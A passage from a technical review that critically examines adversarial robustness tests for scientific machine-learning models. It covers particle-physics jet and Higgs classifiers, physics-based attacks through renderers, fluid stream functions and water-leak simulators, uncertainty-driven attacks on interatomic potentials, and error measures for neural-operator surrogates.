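The distance is zero for identical histograms and at most 0.83. For small differences, it is roughly the typical relative difference between corresponding bins divided by $\sqrt8$, so a distance of 0.01 means that bins differ by about 3%. The average distance was around 0.01 for both physics datasets and between 0.01 and 0.1 for the weather data. For the intensive care data, it fell to around 0.01 in the attacks with high fooling ratios. LowProFool's distances were typically two to ten times larger.

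RDSA does not preserve the distributions exactly, because it keeps only the draws that change the model's prediction. Suppose it rains after 20% of days, and a model correctly predicts rain whenever humidity exceeds a certain level. The attack redraws each day's humidity until the prediction flips, so days below the level move above it and vice versa, and the share of days above it rises from 20% to 80%. With two classes of equal size, the attack would preserve the overall histogram, but each class would take on the other's humidity. Flek and colleagues suggest that unequal classes are one reason for the larger distances in the weather data.

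The damage to correlations is much greater. If the attack shuffles $n$ of $F$ features, two given features both keep their original values with probability

$$\frac{(F-n)(F-n-1)}{F(F-1)}$$

If we ignore the selection of successful draws, the attack multiplies every correlation by this factor. For the 87 jet features, shuffling ten leaves 78% of each correlation and shuffling forty leaves 29%. Shuffling all 87 removes the correlations entirely, as Flek and colleagues found.

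Flek and colleagues themselves say that physical principles fix the correlations between quantities, and that physicists often understand these correlations better than the distributions of the individual quantities. It is therefore strange for a physical stress test to break the correlations, which are almost certainly right in the simulation, while preserving the distributions, which are more likely to be wrong. Shuffling can also violate the definition of an input. The jet network receives the 30 particles with the highest momenta in descending order, but after shuffling, the twentieth particle can have more momentum than the first.

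Redrawing all 87 features also produces a jet with no connection to the old one, so there is no reason the old label should apply. A high fooling ratio is then weak evidence about the network. Even if a single random draw changed the network's answer only 1% of the time, at least one of 100 draws would change it for about 63% of events.

Flek and colleagues mainly want to use the shuffled events as training data. They argue that training a network on events with unchanged distributions but broken correlations will make it rely more on the correlations. Adding RDSA events to deliberately small training sets improved the results for jets, digits, activities and intensive care, but most kinds of added data, including RDSA events, made the classifiers for Higgs bosons and rain worse.

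The improvements may have a different cause. In the three-feature example, the product of the features determines the class. Redrawing one feature while keeping the label gives the wrong product half the time, so training on such events would make the network rely less on this relation. Training with randomly replaced features also resembles dropout, a standard technique that hides random inputs to keep a network from depending too much on any one of them.

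A 2025 competition tested how well this kind of training protects against RDSA. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) won with the method described in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*. They made 15 million shuffled jets by redrawing five or ten of the 87 features and keeping the original labels. They skipped the step that checks whether the model is fooled, which also removed the bias towards successful draws. Their networks correctly classified 88% of clean jets and about 72% of attacked jets. The second-best entry's average of these two accuracies was two percentage points lower.

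### Choosing the least visible change

CONSERVAttack, which Bechtle and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to preserve correlations as well. For each feature of each event, it uses the sign of the loss gradient to decide whether to raise or lower the value. It then lists candidate changes in that direction, in equal steps, and calculates how each one would alter the statistics of the whole dataset. The attack picks the candidate with the lowest cost:

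$$\alpha D_{JS}+\beta\Delta_F,\qquad \Delta_F=\frac{\lVert C_{\text{adv}}-C_{\text{clean}}\rVert_F}{\lVert C_{\text{clean}}\rVert_F}$$

Here $C_{\text{clean}}$ and $C_{\text{adv}}$ are the tables of correlations between all pairs of features before and after the attack, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The weight $\alpha$ was 4 for the Higgs data and 6.5 for jets, and $\beta$ was 1 for both. If every candidate exceeds a cap on either measure, the attack leaves the feature unchanged. It makes ten passes through the data and stops changing events once they fool the network, but still counts them in the statistics.

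The cost function leaves out the model's loss because every candidate should raise that loss, at least if the step is small. The attack picks the candidate that changes the distributions and correlations least. This search is computationally feasible because changing one value affects only two bins of one histogram and the correlations of one feature.

A larger change to one event can disturb the histogram less than a smaller one. Suppose the attack has raised one jet's momentum from 55 to 65 GeV and now has to lower another jet's momentum from 65 GeV. Lowering it to 55 GeV swaps the two momenta and restores the histogram exactly, whereas lowering it to 60 GeV leaves one bin an event short and another with one too many. The cost function does not limit how far a single event can move relative to its measurement uncertainty.

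Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks for each of two tasks. On simulated Higgs events with 30 features, the attack changed the predicted class of 89% of events on average. The Jensen–Shannon distance stayed below 0.02 in all but one run, and $\Delta_F$ stayed below 0.2. On the 87-feature jets, the average fooling ratio was 0.675, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.045, and $\Delta_F$ was 0.182.

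They say there is no set threshold for significance and judge the plots by eye. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% per bin. Two independent samples of 10,000 events in 200 bins would differ by about 20% per bin by chance, so the change to the Higgs distributions is small. The jets' distance of 0.045 corresponds to about 13%, which is easier to notice in a large sample.

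$\Delta_F$ understates the change in correlations because its denominator includes each feature's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With 87 features, a $\Delta_F$ of 0.182 means that the other correlations changed by at least 0.02 (root mean square). In a sample of 10,000 events, a weak correlation has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.01. A shift of 0.02 would be too small to see in one cell of a coloured chart, but a test that combined all 3,741 pairs would probably detect it. By the earlier estimate, RDSA with ten shuffled features would give a $\Delta_F$ of at most 0.22, so CONSERVAttack may not preserve the jets' correlations much better than RDSA does.

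Small changes can fool this kind of network. For another task in the same competition, *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) used plain gradient descent with no constraint on distributions or correlations. The attack raised the loss until the predicted class changed, then reduced the total size of the perturbation while the jet stayed misclassified. It fooled the network on all 5,000 jets, with absolute changes totaling about 0.0012 per jet. CONSERVAttack's smallest allowed change to a single jet feature was 0.005. If both groups scaled the inputs the same way, much smaller changes would have been enough, and might also have disturbed the histograms less.

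### Derived features and moved labels

Of the 30 Higgs features, 17 are primitive quantities measured by the detector, such as momenta and angles. The other 13 are calculated from these. One is the ratio of the lepton's transverse momentum (the part perpendicular to the beam) to that of the tau particle. If the two momenta are 40 and 50 GeV, the ratio is 0.8. CONSERVAttack as published changes each feature separately and does not recompute the derived ones. It could raise the lepton's momentum to 42 GeV and leave the ratio at 0.8, although the correct value would be 0.84.

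No flaw in a detector or simulation could produce this event, because the analysis software calculates the ratio from the two momenta. The attack also treats the number of jets as continuous, so an event could have 2.0005 jets. The repair methods described earlier would easily fix both problems.

A toy example by Bechtle and colleagues shows a different problem. The signal events cluster around the centre of a plane, and the background events form a ring around them. The attack moved many background events into the centre, often along the axes, where changing one coordinate is enough. The classifier mistook 35% of the background events for signal. But because the original classes barely overlap, an event at the centre is most likely signal, and even the best possible classifier would label it that way. The attack therefore exploited the lack of a limit on individual changes and revealed no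 weakness in the classifier.

The same could be happening in the Higgs data. Bechtle and colleagues computed attacks on each of ten networks that had the same design but different random starting weights, then tested the attacks on all ten. On average, about 70% of the attacked events fooled the networks, so the attacks depend little on which network they were computed for. The networks may share a real weakness, or the events may have moved into the region where the other class belongs.

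### What a second classifier detects

Bechtle and colleagues tried two defences on the Higgs data. In the first, they retrained the network over ten rounds, each time adding newly attacked events with their original labels. This reduced the fooling ratio from about 0.70 to about 0.20 when averaged over the rounds, or to 0.15 when using the best round from each run. The lower figure is optimistic because the best round was chosen after seeing the results.

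These tests reused attacks computed on networks without the defence. Bechtle and colleagues note that it is very hard to make a network robust against attacks that use its own gradients. They consider the weaker test with reused attacks more realistic, since a flaw in the simulation would not depend on the network's gradients. That is reasonable, but it makes 0.70 a better starting point than the headline figure of 0.89.

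The second defence is a detector, a separate network trained to distinguish attacked events from clean ones. Discarding the events it flagged reduced the fooling ratio to between 0.05 and 0.08. The detector finds a difference that the standard checks miss, so most of the attacked events lie in regions where the simulation produces few events of either class.

How much this counts against the attack depends on what the detector has learned. If it compares the lepton-to-tau ratio with the two momenta, or looks for fractional jet counts, it is finding impossible events. If it has found an unusual combination of three or more independent measurements, the events might still reveal a real flaw in the simulation, which isn't guaranteed to get such combinations right. Recomputing the derived features and retraining the detector would help to separate the two explanations. Broken formulas can't fully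 explain the detection, because a detector also worked on the jets, whose features are all primitive. However, that detector could have picked up on particles that were no longer in order of momentum.

Preserving more of the dependence between features made little difference to detection. Bechtle and colleagues replaced linear correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only when two features are independent. Distance correlation took so much computation that they used only 2,500 attacked events for training and 1,000 for testing. With equally small samples, the new attack fooled the networks less often than the original, but the detectors performed almost equally well on both. Distance correlation between pairs of features still misses relations among three features. In the example with the product, it is zero for every pair before and after the attack.

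They also ran the jet detector on real collisions recorded by the CMS experiment in 2012. At strict settings, it accepted around 80% of clean simulated events and nearly the same share of real ones. If 10% of the real events had resembled the attacked ones, and the detector had caught 90% of those, it would have accepted only about 73% of the real events. Large numbers of such events therefore seem unlikely, although the results for real data varied more between runs. A drawback of this defence is that, at these settings, the detector discards about a fifth of the clean events.

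More clean jets were flagged in two, three or four of ten runs than independent errors would explain. Bechtle and colleagues take this as evidence that certain simulated events resemble attacked ones. But repeated errors on the same events are normal, because some inputs are harder than others for any classifier.

### Limiting each event as well

In a May 2026 paper, Flek and colleagues combine constraints on the dataset with a limit on each change. They object that MiniFool can shift a feature in the same direction across the entire sample, which visibly distorts the feature's distribution and breaks their requirement that changes have no preferred direction.

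Their attack is a version of PGD that maximises

$$L-\lambda_{\chi^2}\,\chi^2-\lambda_\Delta\,\langle z^2\rangle,\qquad z_i=\frac{x_i'-x_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The first term is the classifier's loss. The second penalises differences between the histograms of the original and altered data. The third, which Flek and colleagues call a Gaussian prior, is MiniFool's mean squared change, averaged over events as well as features. No feature may move by more than $3\sigma_i$. The attack also multiplies each step by $\exp(-z_i^2/2)$, so once a feature has moved by $2\sigma_i$, its steps are 14% as long as at the start.

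Under these limits, the fooling ratio fell to 2–3%. The table shows the area under the curve, defined earlier, and the loss of signal efficiency. Signal efficiency is the share of signal events a classifier keeps when it rejects a fixed share of the background. The last column gives the efficiency loss for a simple selection with fixed thresholds, such as requiring a jet momentum above 60 GeV.

| Task | Area under the curve, clean | Area under the curve, attacked | Efficiency loss, network | Efficiency loss, thresholds |
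|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |

Missing energy is the momentum imbalance left by particles that escape the detector. The losses of 0.027, 0.012 and 0.010 in the area under the curve are small but measurable. Flek and colleagues found that most of the misclassified events were already close to the decision threshold.

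They conclude that networks are much more sensitive than simple thresholds. The first task supports this, but in the second the two losses differ by only 0.005, with an uncertainty of about 0.006. The comparison also favours the thresholds, because the attack targeted the networks. An attack on the thresholds would raise jets at 59 GeV by 2%, which is one $\sigma$. Even under attack, the network kept 58% of top-quark events, compared with 39% for the thresholds when not attacked.

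The choice of features can make a small uncertainty unrealistic. For the missing-energy task, Flek and colleagues allowed a 4% uncertainty in a track's momentum along one axis perpendicular to the beam, but only 0.1% along the other. Raising the first component of a diagonal track by 4% turns the track by 0.02 radians, about 25 times the angular uncertainty they assumed in the other two tasks. Changing the track's total transverse momentum and its angle separately would avoid this.

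### Which term prevents one-sided shifts

The mean of $z^2$ keeps changes small but doesn't depend on their direction, because squaring removes the sign. It is 0.25 if every event moves up by half a $\sigma$, and also 0.25 if half the events move up and half move down by that amount. The term therefore doesn't favour perturbations that are symmetric around zero over shifts in one direction, contrary to what Flek and colleagues write. The factor $\exp(-z_i^2/2)$ has the same symmetry.

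The histogram penalty discourages one-sided shifts. Suppose jet momenta follow a bell curve with a spread of 50 GeV and have an uncertainty of 2 GeV. Raising 100,000 jets by 1 GeV each adds about 40 to $\chi^2$. Raising a random half by 1 GeV and lowering the rest by the same amount blurs the histogram slightly and adds less than 0.01. One could penalise one-sided shifts directly by adding the square of the mean of $z$ for each feature, which is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second.

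The histograms should be separate for signal and background. If a network associates high momentum with signal, the attack lowers the momentum of signal events and raises that of background events. In a combined histogram, these shifts partly cancel.

The assumption that realistic errors have no preferred direction is also debatable. A miscalibrated detector can raise every measured momentum by 1%, and physicists often worry most about such shared errors. Flek and colleagues' attack represents only errors that would not show up in the distributions. It leaves out shared errors because physicists can measure them there and correct them.

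### Attacks as estimates of systematic uncertainty

A systematic uncertainty covers errors that do not average out as more data arrive. If physicists believe that a network keeps 60% of signal events but it really keeps 58%, they will underestimate the rate of the process by 3.3%, however many collisions they record.

Flek and colleagues propose estimating such errors with their attack. Physicists would first set limits on each feature from the known precision of the detector, then attack the simulated events. They would check that the marginal distributions and linear correlations have not changed noticeably and that a second classifier cannot detect the attacked events. The remaining change in efficiency would indicate how much the result might depend on unchecked relations between features. Existing methods could miss this effect because they vary known parameters of the simulation.

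For the top-quark events, the second classifier had an area under the curve of 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing, but this does not prove that the clean and attacked events are indistinguishable. The original network's area under the curve fell from 0.842 to 0.815, so the attack must have changed the joint distribution of at least one class. If the attacked events of each class had followed the same joint distribution as the clean ones, the network would have given both the same spread of scores, and its performance could not have changed.

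If the scores follow bell curves and both classes contribute equally to the loss, the original network's score alone would separate clean from attacked top-quark events with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.52. The second classifier had the same design, so it could have represented this score, but it did not learn it. Comparing the original network's scores directly would be a better test. With 10,000 events in each sample, the difference in mean score would be about five times its standard error.

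The estimate also has no clear probability. Flek and colleagues call it an envelope within the assumed uncertainties, not a guaranteed bias in nature. Independent errors would push some events towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one, so they would largely cancel across 100,000 events. The attack pushes every event towards the wrong answer. A real flaw would do the same only if a common cause happened to push all the events that way, so treating a loss of 0.020 as an ordinary one-standard-deviation uncertainty probably exaggerates the risk. The envelope is not a strict maximum, since the search can miss more damaging changes and wider limits would allow more damage.

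Retraining on clean and attacked events together made the remaining losses compatible with zero in all three tasks. But the attacked events were generated by attacking the original networks, so anyone who wants to report a smaller uncertainty for a retrained network should run new attacks on that network.

Bechtle and colleagues suggest a rule for when to add an uncertainty. None is needed if the fooling ratio after removing detected events is no larger than the known uncertainties, and the detector flags similar shares of real and simulated events. Otherwise, physicists should look for an overlooked flaw and add an uncertainty if they cannot find one. Since 5–8% of Higgs events still fool the network, a precise measurement could easily need an added uncertainty under this rule. Many of these events might no longer fool the network if the attack respected the formulas for derived features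 and the precision of the particle detector.

Real data could provide a tighter limit. Physicists already compare a classifier's scores for real and simulated events in control regions set aside for validation. If the scores agree there, any flaw affecting those events must be too small to shift the scores visibly. But the region where physicists look for the signal may have different flaws. Bechtle and colleagues simulated this by constraining CONSERVAttack only in the control region of the Higgs data and allowing arbitrary changes elsewhere. The control region still looked normal, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.05 and a $\Delta_F$ of about 0.09, while nearly every event outside it fooled the network. Arbitrary changes would fool almost any classifier, so the high fooling rate is weak evidence about this network in particular. The test does show that agreement in a control region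 cannot by itself limit errors elsewhere.

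## Perturbing a physical cause and recomputing the data

An attack can change a cause of the data, rather than the data itself, and then recompute the data with a physical model. If $z$ is the cause and $G$ is the model, the attack searches over $z$ and the input is $x=G(z)$. Every input it tries obeys the physical laws that $G$ obeys, so the attack doesn't have to correct inputs that break those laws.

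For the massless particle, $z$ could be the three momentum components, and $G$ would compute the energy from them. For IceCube, $z$ could be the efficiencies of the 180 sensors in an event's images, or a set of timing delays, which would let a pulse move to a neighbouring dark pixel.

### Passing the gradient through the model

If $G$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to the cause:

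$$\nabla_z L=J^\top\nabla_x L,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial z_j}$$

Suppose a light sensor has three lit pixels with 10, 4 and 1 photoelectrons, and the loss has slopes of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5 with respect to them. The slope for the sensor's relative efficiency is $10\times0.2-4\times0.3+1\times0.5=1.3$, so a 1% change in efficiency can raise the loss by 0.013. An attack that changes each pixel independently by 1% can raise it by 0.037, because it can darken the second pixel while brightening the other two.

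The choice of $z$ also determines which changes the attack favours. A gradient step in $z$ changes the data by roughly $\alpha JJ^\top\nabla_xL$. If the causes have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the resulting data errors have covariance $\sigma^2JJ^\top$. To first order, attacking $z$ is therefore the same as running the covariance version of MiniFool with that matrix.

When $G$ is not differentiable, the attack can estimate each slope by running the model with $z_j$ slightly raised and slightly lowered, which takes two runs per parameter at each step. Some equation solvers support the adjoint method, which takes less computation because it finds all the slopes in one extra backward calculation. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) uses solver derivatives of this kind.

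Computer-vision researchers tried both routes early on. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed a renderer, a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional scene, in front of two image classifiers. They attacked 233 images using a differentiable renderer and measured how often the predicted class changed.

| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
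|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The high success rate for surface directions is less impressive than it looks because the attack could tilt the surface separately at every pixel, and independent tilts generally don't fit together into a real surface. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao et al., 2018) avoids this by moving the corner points of a triangle mesh and computing the surface directions from them.

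Zeng and colleagues also used a more realistic renderer that was not differentiable. Their search over 14 adjustable parameters fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102. The search's low success rate is poor evidence that the classifiers are robust to physical changes because, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, a better optimiser might find more examples.

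### An incompressible flow

In two dimensions, an incompressible fluid with velocity components $u$ and $v$ must satisfy $\partial u/\partial x+\partial v/\partial y=0$, where $x$ and $y$ are now coordinates. Any smooth function $\psi(x,y)$, called a stream function, produces such a flow through

$$u=\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial y},\qquad v=-\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x}$$

The divergence is then $\partial^2\psi/\partial x\,\partial y-\partial^2\psi/\partial y\,\partial x$, which is always zero. An attack can change $\psi$ in any way it likes.

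The same cancellation works on the earlier grid of 1-centimetre cells, where changing the speed through each wall by 1 millimetre per second could create fluid equal to 40% of a cell's volume every second. If $\psi$ is stored at the corners of the cells, the speed through each wall is the difference between $\psi$ at its two ends, divided by the wall's length. Raising $\psi$ at one corner by $10^{-5}$ square metres per second then changes the speed through the four walls that meet there by 1 millimetre per second. The added flow circles the corner, so each of the four surrounding cells gains as much fluid through one wall as it loses through another.

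Even a sign step on $\psi$ keeps the divergence at zero. If FGSM moves $\psi$ up or down by $\varepsilon$ at every corner, the speed through each wall changes by either zero or $2\varepsilon$ divided by the wall's length. But a limit on $\psi$ doesn't limit the velocity well, because a swirl 1 centimetre wide can be ten times as fast as one 10 centimetres wide for the same change in $\psi$. It is better to limit the velocity and shrink the whole perturbation of $\psi$ whenever the velocity exceeds that limit.

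An attack on only part of the flow should likewise fade out $\psi$ rather than the velocity, as Bridson, Hourihan and Nordenstam (2007) point out for animating smoke and water in *Curl-Noise for Procedural Fluid Flow*. Directly fading a velocity perturbation of 1 millimetre per second linearly to zero over 5 centimetres in its own direction creates or destroys fluid equal to 2% of the local volume per second.

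Boundary conditions need separate treatment. Suppose there is a solid wall along $y=0$ and the attack adds $a\sin(kx)$ to $\psi$. This adds $-ak\cos(kx)$ to $v$, so fluid flows through the wall even though the divergence is zero. To prevent this, the change in $\psi$ has to be constant along the wall. Multiplying it by $y/d$ near the wall, where $d$ is the width of the transition, achieves this:

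$$\delta\psi=a\,\frac yd\sin(kx),\qquad \delta v=-\frac{aky}{d}\cos(kx),\qquad \delta u=\frac ad\sin(kx)$$

At $y=0$, $\delta v$ is now zero, but $\delta u$ is not, so the fluid slides along the wall. A viscous fluid sticks to the wall, so both must be zero there. Replacing $y/d$ with $(y/d)^2$ makes both zero.

For obstacles of any shape, Bridson and colleagues replace $y$ with the distance to the nearest solid. That distance has kinks where the nearest point switches from one surface to another, which can make the velocity jump. *Differentiable Curl-Noise* (Ding and Batty, 2023) develops a smooth version for two-dimensional flows.

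These conditions can also exclude legitimate changes. The difference in $\psi$ between the two walls of a channel equals the flow rate per unit of depth, so an attack that fixes $\psi$ on both walls cannot change the flow rate. The attack should instead let $\psi$ on one wall rise or fall by the same amount everywhere. Some flows, such as the flow around a well that injects water, have no stream function. *Deep Fluids* (2018) describes a network that generates fluid simulations from a stream function. It notes that predicting velocity directly works better near a liquid's free surface, where the data contain some divergence.

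A stream function guarantees only that fluid is conserved. The altered field can be a valid starting point for a simulation, but it usually isn't a steady flow, because it need not balance the forces on the fluid. For an attack on steady flows, $z$ should be something like the inlet speed, and $G$ should be a full flow solver.

### Leaks that a detector misses

Li and colleagues attacked a water plant by editing its flow readings, so they had to know the relations between the readings. Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks*, open a simulated leak instead. The cause $z$ is the leak's location, area and starting time. The hydraulic simulator EPANET computes the resulting pressures, which are the detector's input. Stahlhofen and colleagues call such attacks "intrinsically physics-constrained" because changing the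 system itself produces readings that reflect physical processes.

This approach also makes the correct answer clear. The attacker opened a leak, so a detector that reports none is wrong. An attack that edits pressure readings directly may leave it unclear whether the new readings should count as a leak.

The detector predicts the pressure at each sensor from the other sensors with a linear model and raises an alarm when the predictions are too far off. Stahlhofen and colleagues looked for the detector's least sensitive point, the junction where the largest three-hour leak could occur without raising an alarm at any time.

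Their most thorough method is a bisection search over the leak's area. It simulates a leak of a given size at every junction and starting time. If any leak goes undetected, the search drops the junctions and times where the detector always raised an alarm and tries a larger leak. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. This finds the least sensitive point as long as larger leaks are never harder to detect. They also tried two genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate promising locations and times. One describes each junction by its position in the pipe network, so a small mutation leads to a nearby junction.

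They trained the detector on five days of data and searched the following days. On the Hanoi network, which has 31 junctions and one reservoir, the weakest points lay next to the reservoir. Much more water flows through the pipes there, so a leak causes a smaller drop in pressure. They assumed that a utility would guard these junctions, so they excluded them and searched again. The weakest point was then junction 10 in a two-day search and junction 23 in a nine-day search. The genetic algorithms found the right junction in all 20 trials.

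L-Town, a more realistic network, has 782 junctions, two reservoirs and a tank. Leaks of 100 square centimetres near the water sources went undetected. One weak area lay just downstream of the tank, where a nearby pressure sensor missed leaks because it measured only the water flowing in. With those points excluded, the bisection search found an undetected leak of 80 square centimetres at another junction. Some of the ten genetic searches missed this junction, while others found a larger undetected leak there. The genetic searches could vary the starting time freely, whereas the bisection search tried only three starting times.

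A leak of 80 square centimetres is a hole about 10 centimetres wide. At a typical mains pressure of 4 bar, it would lose more than 100 litres per second if the pressure held. A flow meter at the reservoir would probably reveal such a loss. The results therefore show a weakness in this pressure-based detector, which a real utility might cover with other instruments. The utility could also add a sensor near the weak junction and repeat the search.

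### Molecules on which networks disagree

Chemists simulate molecules with interatomic potentials, models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from the atoms' positions. A neural network can do this in milliseconds after training on quantum-mechanical calculations that may take hours each. But it can fail badly on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data, which makes simulated molecules fly apart or collapse.

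A standard attack doesn't fit this problem because moving an atom changes the correct energy and forces. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, train five networks on different splits of the data and move the atoms to where the networks disagree. The attack maximises

$$p(X)\,\sigma_F^2(X),\qquad p(X)\propto e^{-\bar E(X)/kT}$$

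Here $X$ is the geometry, $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the predicted forces across the networks, $\bar E$ is their average predicted energy and $T$ is the temperature. The weight $p$ is the Boltzmann factor, which makes high-energy geometries unlikely. Taking the logarithm shows how the two parts compete, because the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\ln\sigma_F^2+\frac{\bar F}{kT}$$

where $\bar F$ is the average predicted force. The first term moves the atoms towards disagreement, and the second moves them back towards lower energy.

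Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set $kT$ to 20 kcal/mol, which corresponds to about 10,000 kelvin. A geometry 20 kcal/mol higher in energy is then worth choosing if its variance is at least 2.7 times as large, and one 100 kcal/mol higher is worth choosing if its variance is at least 148 times as large. At room temperature, the weight would confine the attack to geometries that ordinary simulations already reach.

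They then calculate the correct energies and forces for the new geometries, add them to the training data, retrain the networks and attack again. For ammonia, they started with 78 geometries and used density functional theory, a common quantum-mechanical method. Ammonia's nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogen atoms, and the initial networks underestimated the energy barrier for this motion by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round of 30 attacks, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol, although nobody had added the path across the barrier to the training data.

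None of the simulations run with the initial networks was stable. After two rounds, 83% of simulations were stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly distorted geometries. The amount of data may explain part of this gap, because the random geometries apparently came from a single batch. In a simpler test with an artificial energy function, random sampling collected more data but had a median error two to three times as large.

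Moving atoms individually works less well for flexible molecules. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used in tests, such attacks did not make the simulations more stable, even after adding about 20% more training data. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues then perturbed two rotation angles within the molecule, an attack of the form $x=G(z)$. The function $G$ rotates whole groups of atoms, so the attack can't tear the molecule apart by stretching bonds. Seven rounds of about 50 attacks each made the simulations much more stable. A conventional formula supplied the reference forces in this test, so the result doesn't show how the method performs with quantum-mechanical data.

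The energy weight relies on the networks under attack, so if they wrongly predict a very low energy for an impossible geometry, it draws the attack towards that geometry. This happened in a one-dimensional test, where only the fixed number of steps kept the attack from diverging. Disagreement between the networks is also an imperfect guide to error, because they can all make the same mistake. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, report that several recent comparisons found only a weak and unreliable correlation between disagreement and error.

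*Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It uses geometries with known forces to fit a formula, $\sigma_{\text{cal}}=a\hat\sigma^b$, that converts disagreement $\hat\sigma$ into expected error. The attack then minimises $(\sigma_{\text{cal}}-\delta)^2$ to reach a chosen error $\delta$. The real force errors were about twice the target without this calibration. Calibration brought them close to the target up to about 200 meV/Å, but they were still larger than intended beyond that, where the fit had little data.

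They used the method to train models of liquid water, starting from a single arrangement of 64 molecules. The Allegro network gave stable simulations after about 80 training structures, while DeePMD needed about 220 or 350, depending on the target error. Earlier studies often used thousands of structures, but with different networks and reference calculations. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, the field still has no standard way to show that this kind of structure selection beats a well-chosen random sample.

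More recent searches also vary which material the network models. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) searches over chemical compositions and finds that three widely used potentials fail on largely different materials. On one benchmark, more than 90% of random compositions already caused a failure, so the study compares search methods by how many new failures they find.

*MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to propose physical reasons why a potential might fail and test them with simulations that need little compute. The agent found that the potential MACE-MPA-0 sometimes assigns a higher energy to a molecule attached to a surface than to the molecule and surface apart, when the molecule contains oxygen or fluorine. It traced this to a likely problem in the training data by comparing different potentials. Several networks trained on the same data might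 all have made the same error, in which case comparing them would not have revealed it.

### The price of a physical model

Running the model can take most of the computing time. If leaks can start at any full hour over two days, testing one leak size takes about 1,400 simulations on the Hanoi network and 35,000 on L-Town. Cezar and colleagues estimate slopes by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes 583 evaluations per step for 64 water molecules. They can do this because a fast neural network handles each evaluation, and only the final geometries need a quantum-mechanical calculation.

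Errors in $G$ are a more fundamental problem. Liu and colleagues' renderer assumes matt surfaces, distant lamps and light that reaches the camera after a single bounce, so an attack that uses it can't find a classifier's weakness to glare from a shiny surface. In a water network, a wrong pipe roughness in the simulator would shift all the computed pressures. A detector trained on real readings might then raise false alarms on the simulated ones, or miss leaks that it would catch in a real network.

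An attack can reduce such errors by adding only the simulated change to a real measurement:

$$x'=x+G(z+\delta)-G(z)$$

If the simulator overestimates a pressure by the same amount with and without the leak, the error cancels. The result still satisfies any linear equations that both $x$ and $G$ satisfy, but it can break nonlinear ones.

This does not help when $G$ lacks the relevant cause. Particle physicists want to know whether their classifiers would still work if the simulation had unknown flaws, and an attack that varies only the simulation's parameters can't produce those flaws. The leak attack similarly leaves out faulty or manipulated sensors, although Stahlhofen and colleagues include manipulated sensors in their list of possible attacks. A pressure sensor stuck at its last value produces readings that no state of the pipes could produce.

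One remedy is to write the data as $x=G(z)+e$, where $e$ is the measurement error, and perturb $z$ and $e$ together. MiniFool's loss function can keep $e$ within the usual uncertainties, while $G$ accounts for larger changes that have a physical cause. A stuck sensor would still need its own term, because its error can grow far beyond the usual $\sigma$ as the real pressure changes.

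## Learned simulators: boundary conditions and answers that change with the input

In the leak example, a conventional simulator computed the pressures and the attack targeted a separate detector. A neural operator is a neural network that replaces the simulator. It predicts a field, such as the pressure at thousands of points, from a boundary condition, such as the speed of the water entering a pipe. Engineers use these networks as surrogates for equation solvers because a calculation that can take a solver an hour takes them milliseconds.

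A classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, so it is clear when an attack has succeeded. When the input to a surrogate changes, its output nearly always changes a little, and so does the correct answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small change to the pixels, but water that enters a pipe more slowly loses less pressure along the way, so the surrogate should predict a smaller pressure drop.

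### Old and new answers

Let $F$ be the surrogate, $G$ the solver, $x$ the original input and $\delta$ the perturbation. Sun distinguishes three measures of error:

$$E_{\text{pred}}=\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert$$

$$E_{\text{old}}=\lVert F(x+\delta)-G(x)\rVert$$

$$E_{\text{new}}=\lVert F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)\rVert$$

They compare the new prediction with the old prediction, with the old solution, and with the solution recomputed for the altered input.

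Suppose the pressure drop along a channel is 100 pascals at an inlet speed of 5 metres per second and grows with the square of the speed. At 4.25 metres per second it is 72 pascals. A perfect surrogate predicts both values, so $E_{\text{pred}}$ and $E_{\text{old}}$ are 28 and $E_{\text{new}}$ is zero. For a broken surrogate that always predicts 100, $E_{\text{pred}}$ and $E_{\text{old}}$ are zero and $E_{\text{new}}$ is 28. Scoring against the old answers therefore makes the broken surrogate look perfectly robust and the perfect one look vulnerable.

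A large change in the prediction does still prove something if it exceeds what the physics can explain. By the triangle inequality,

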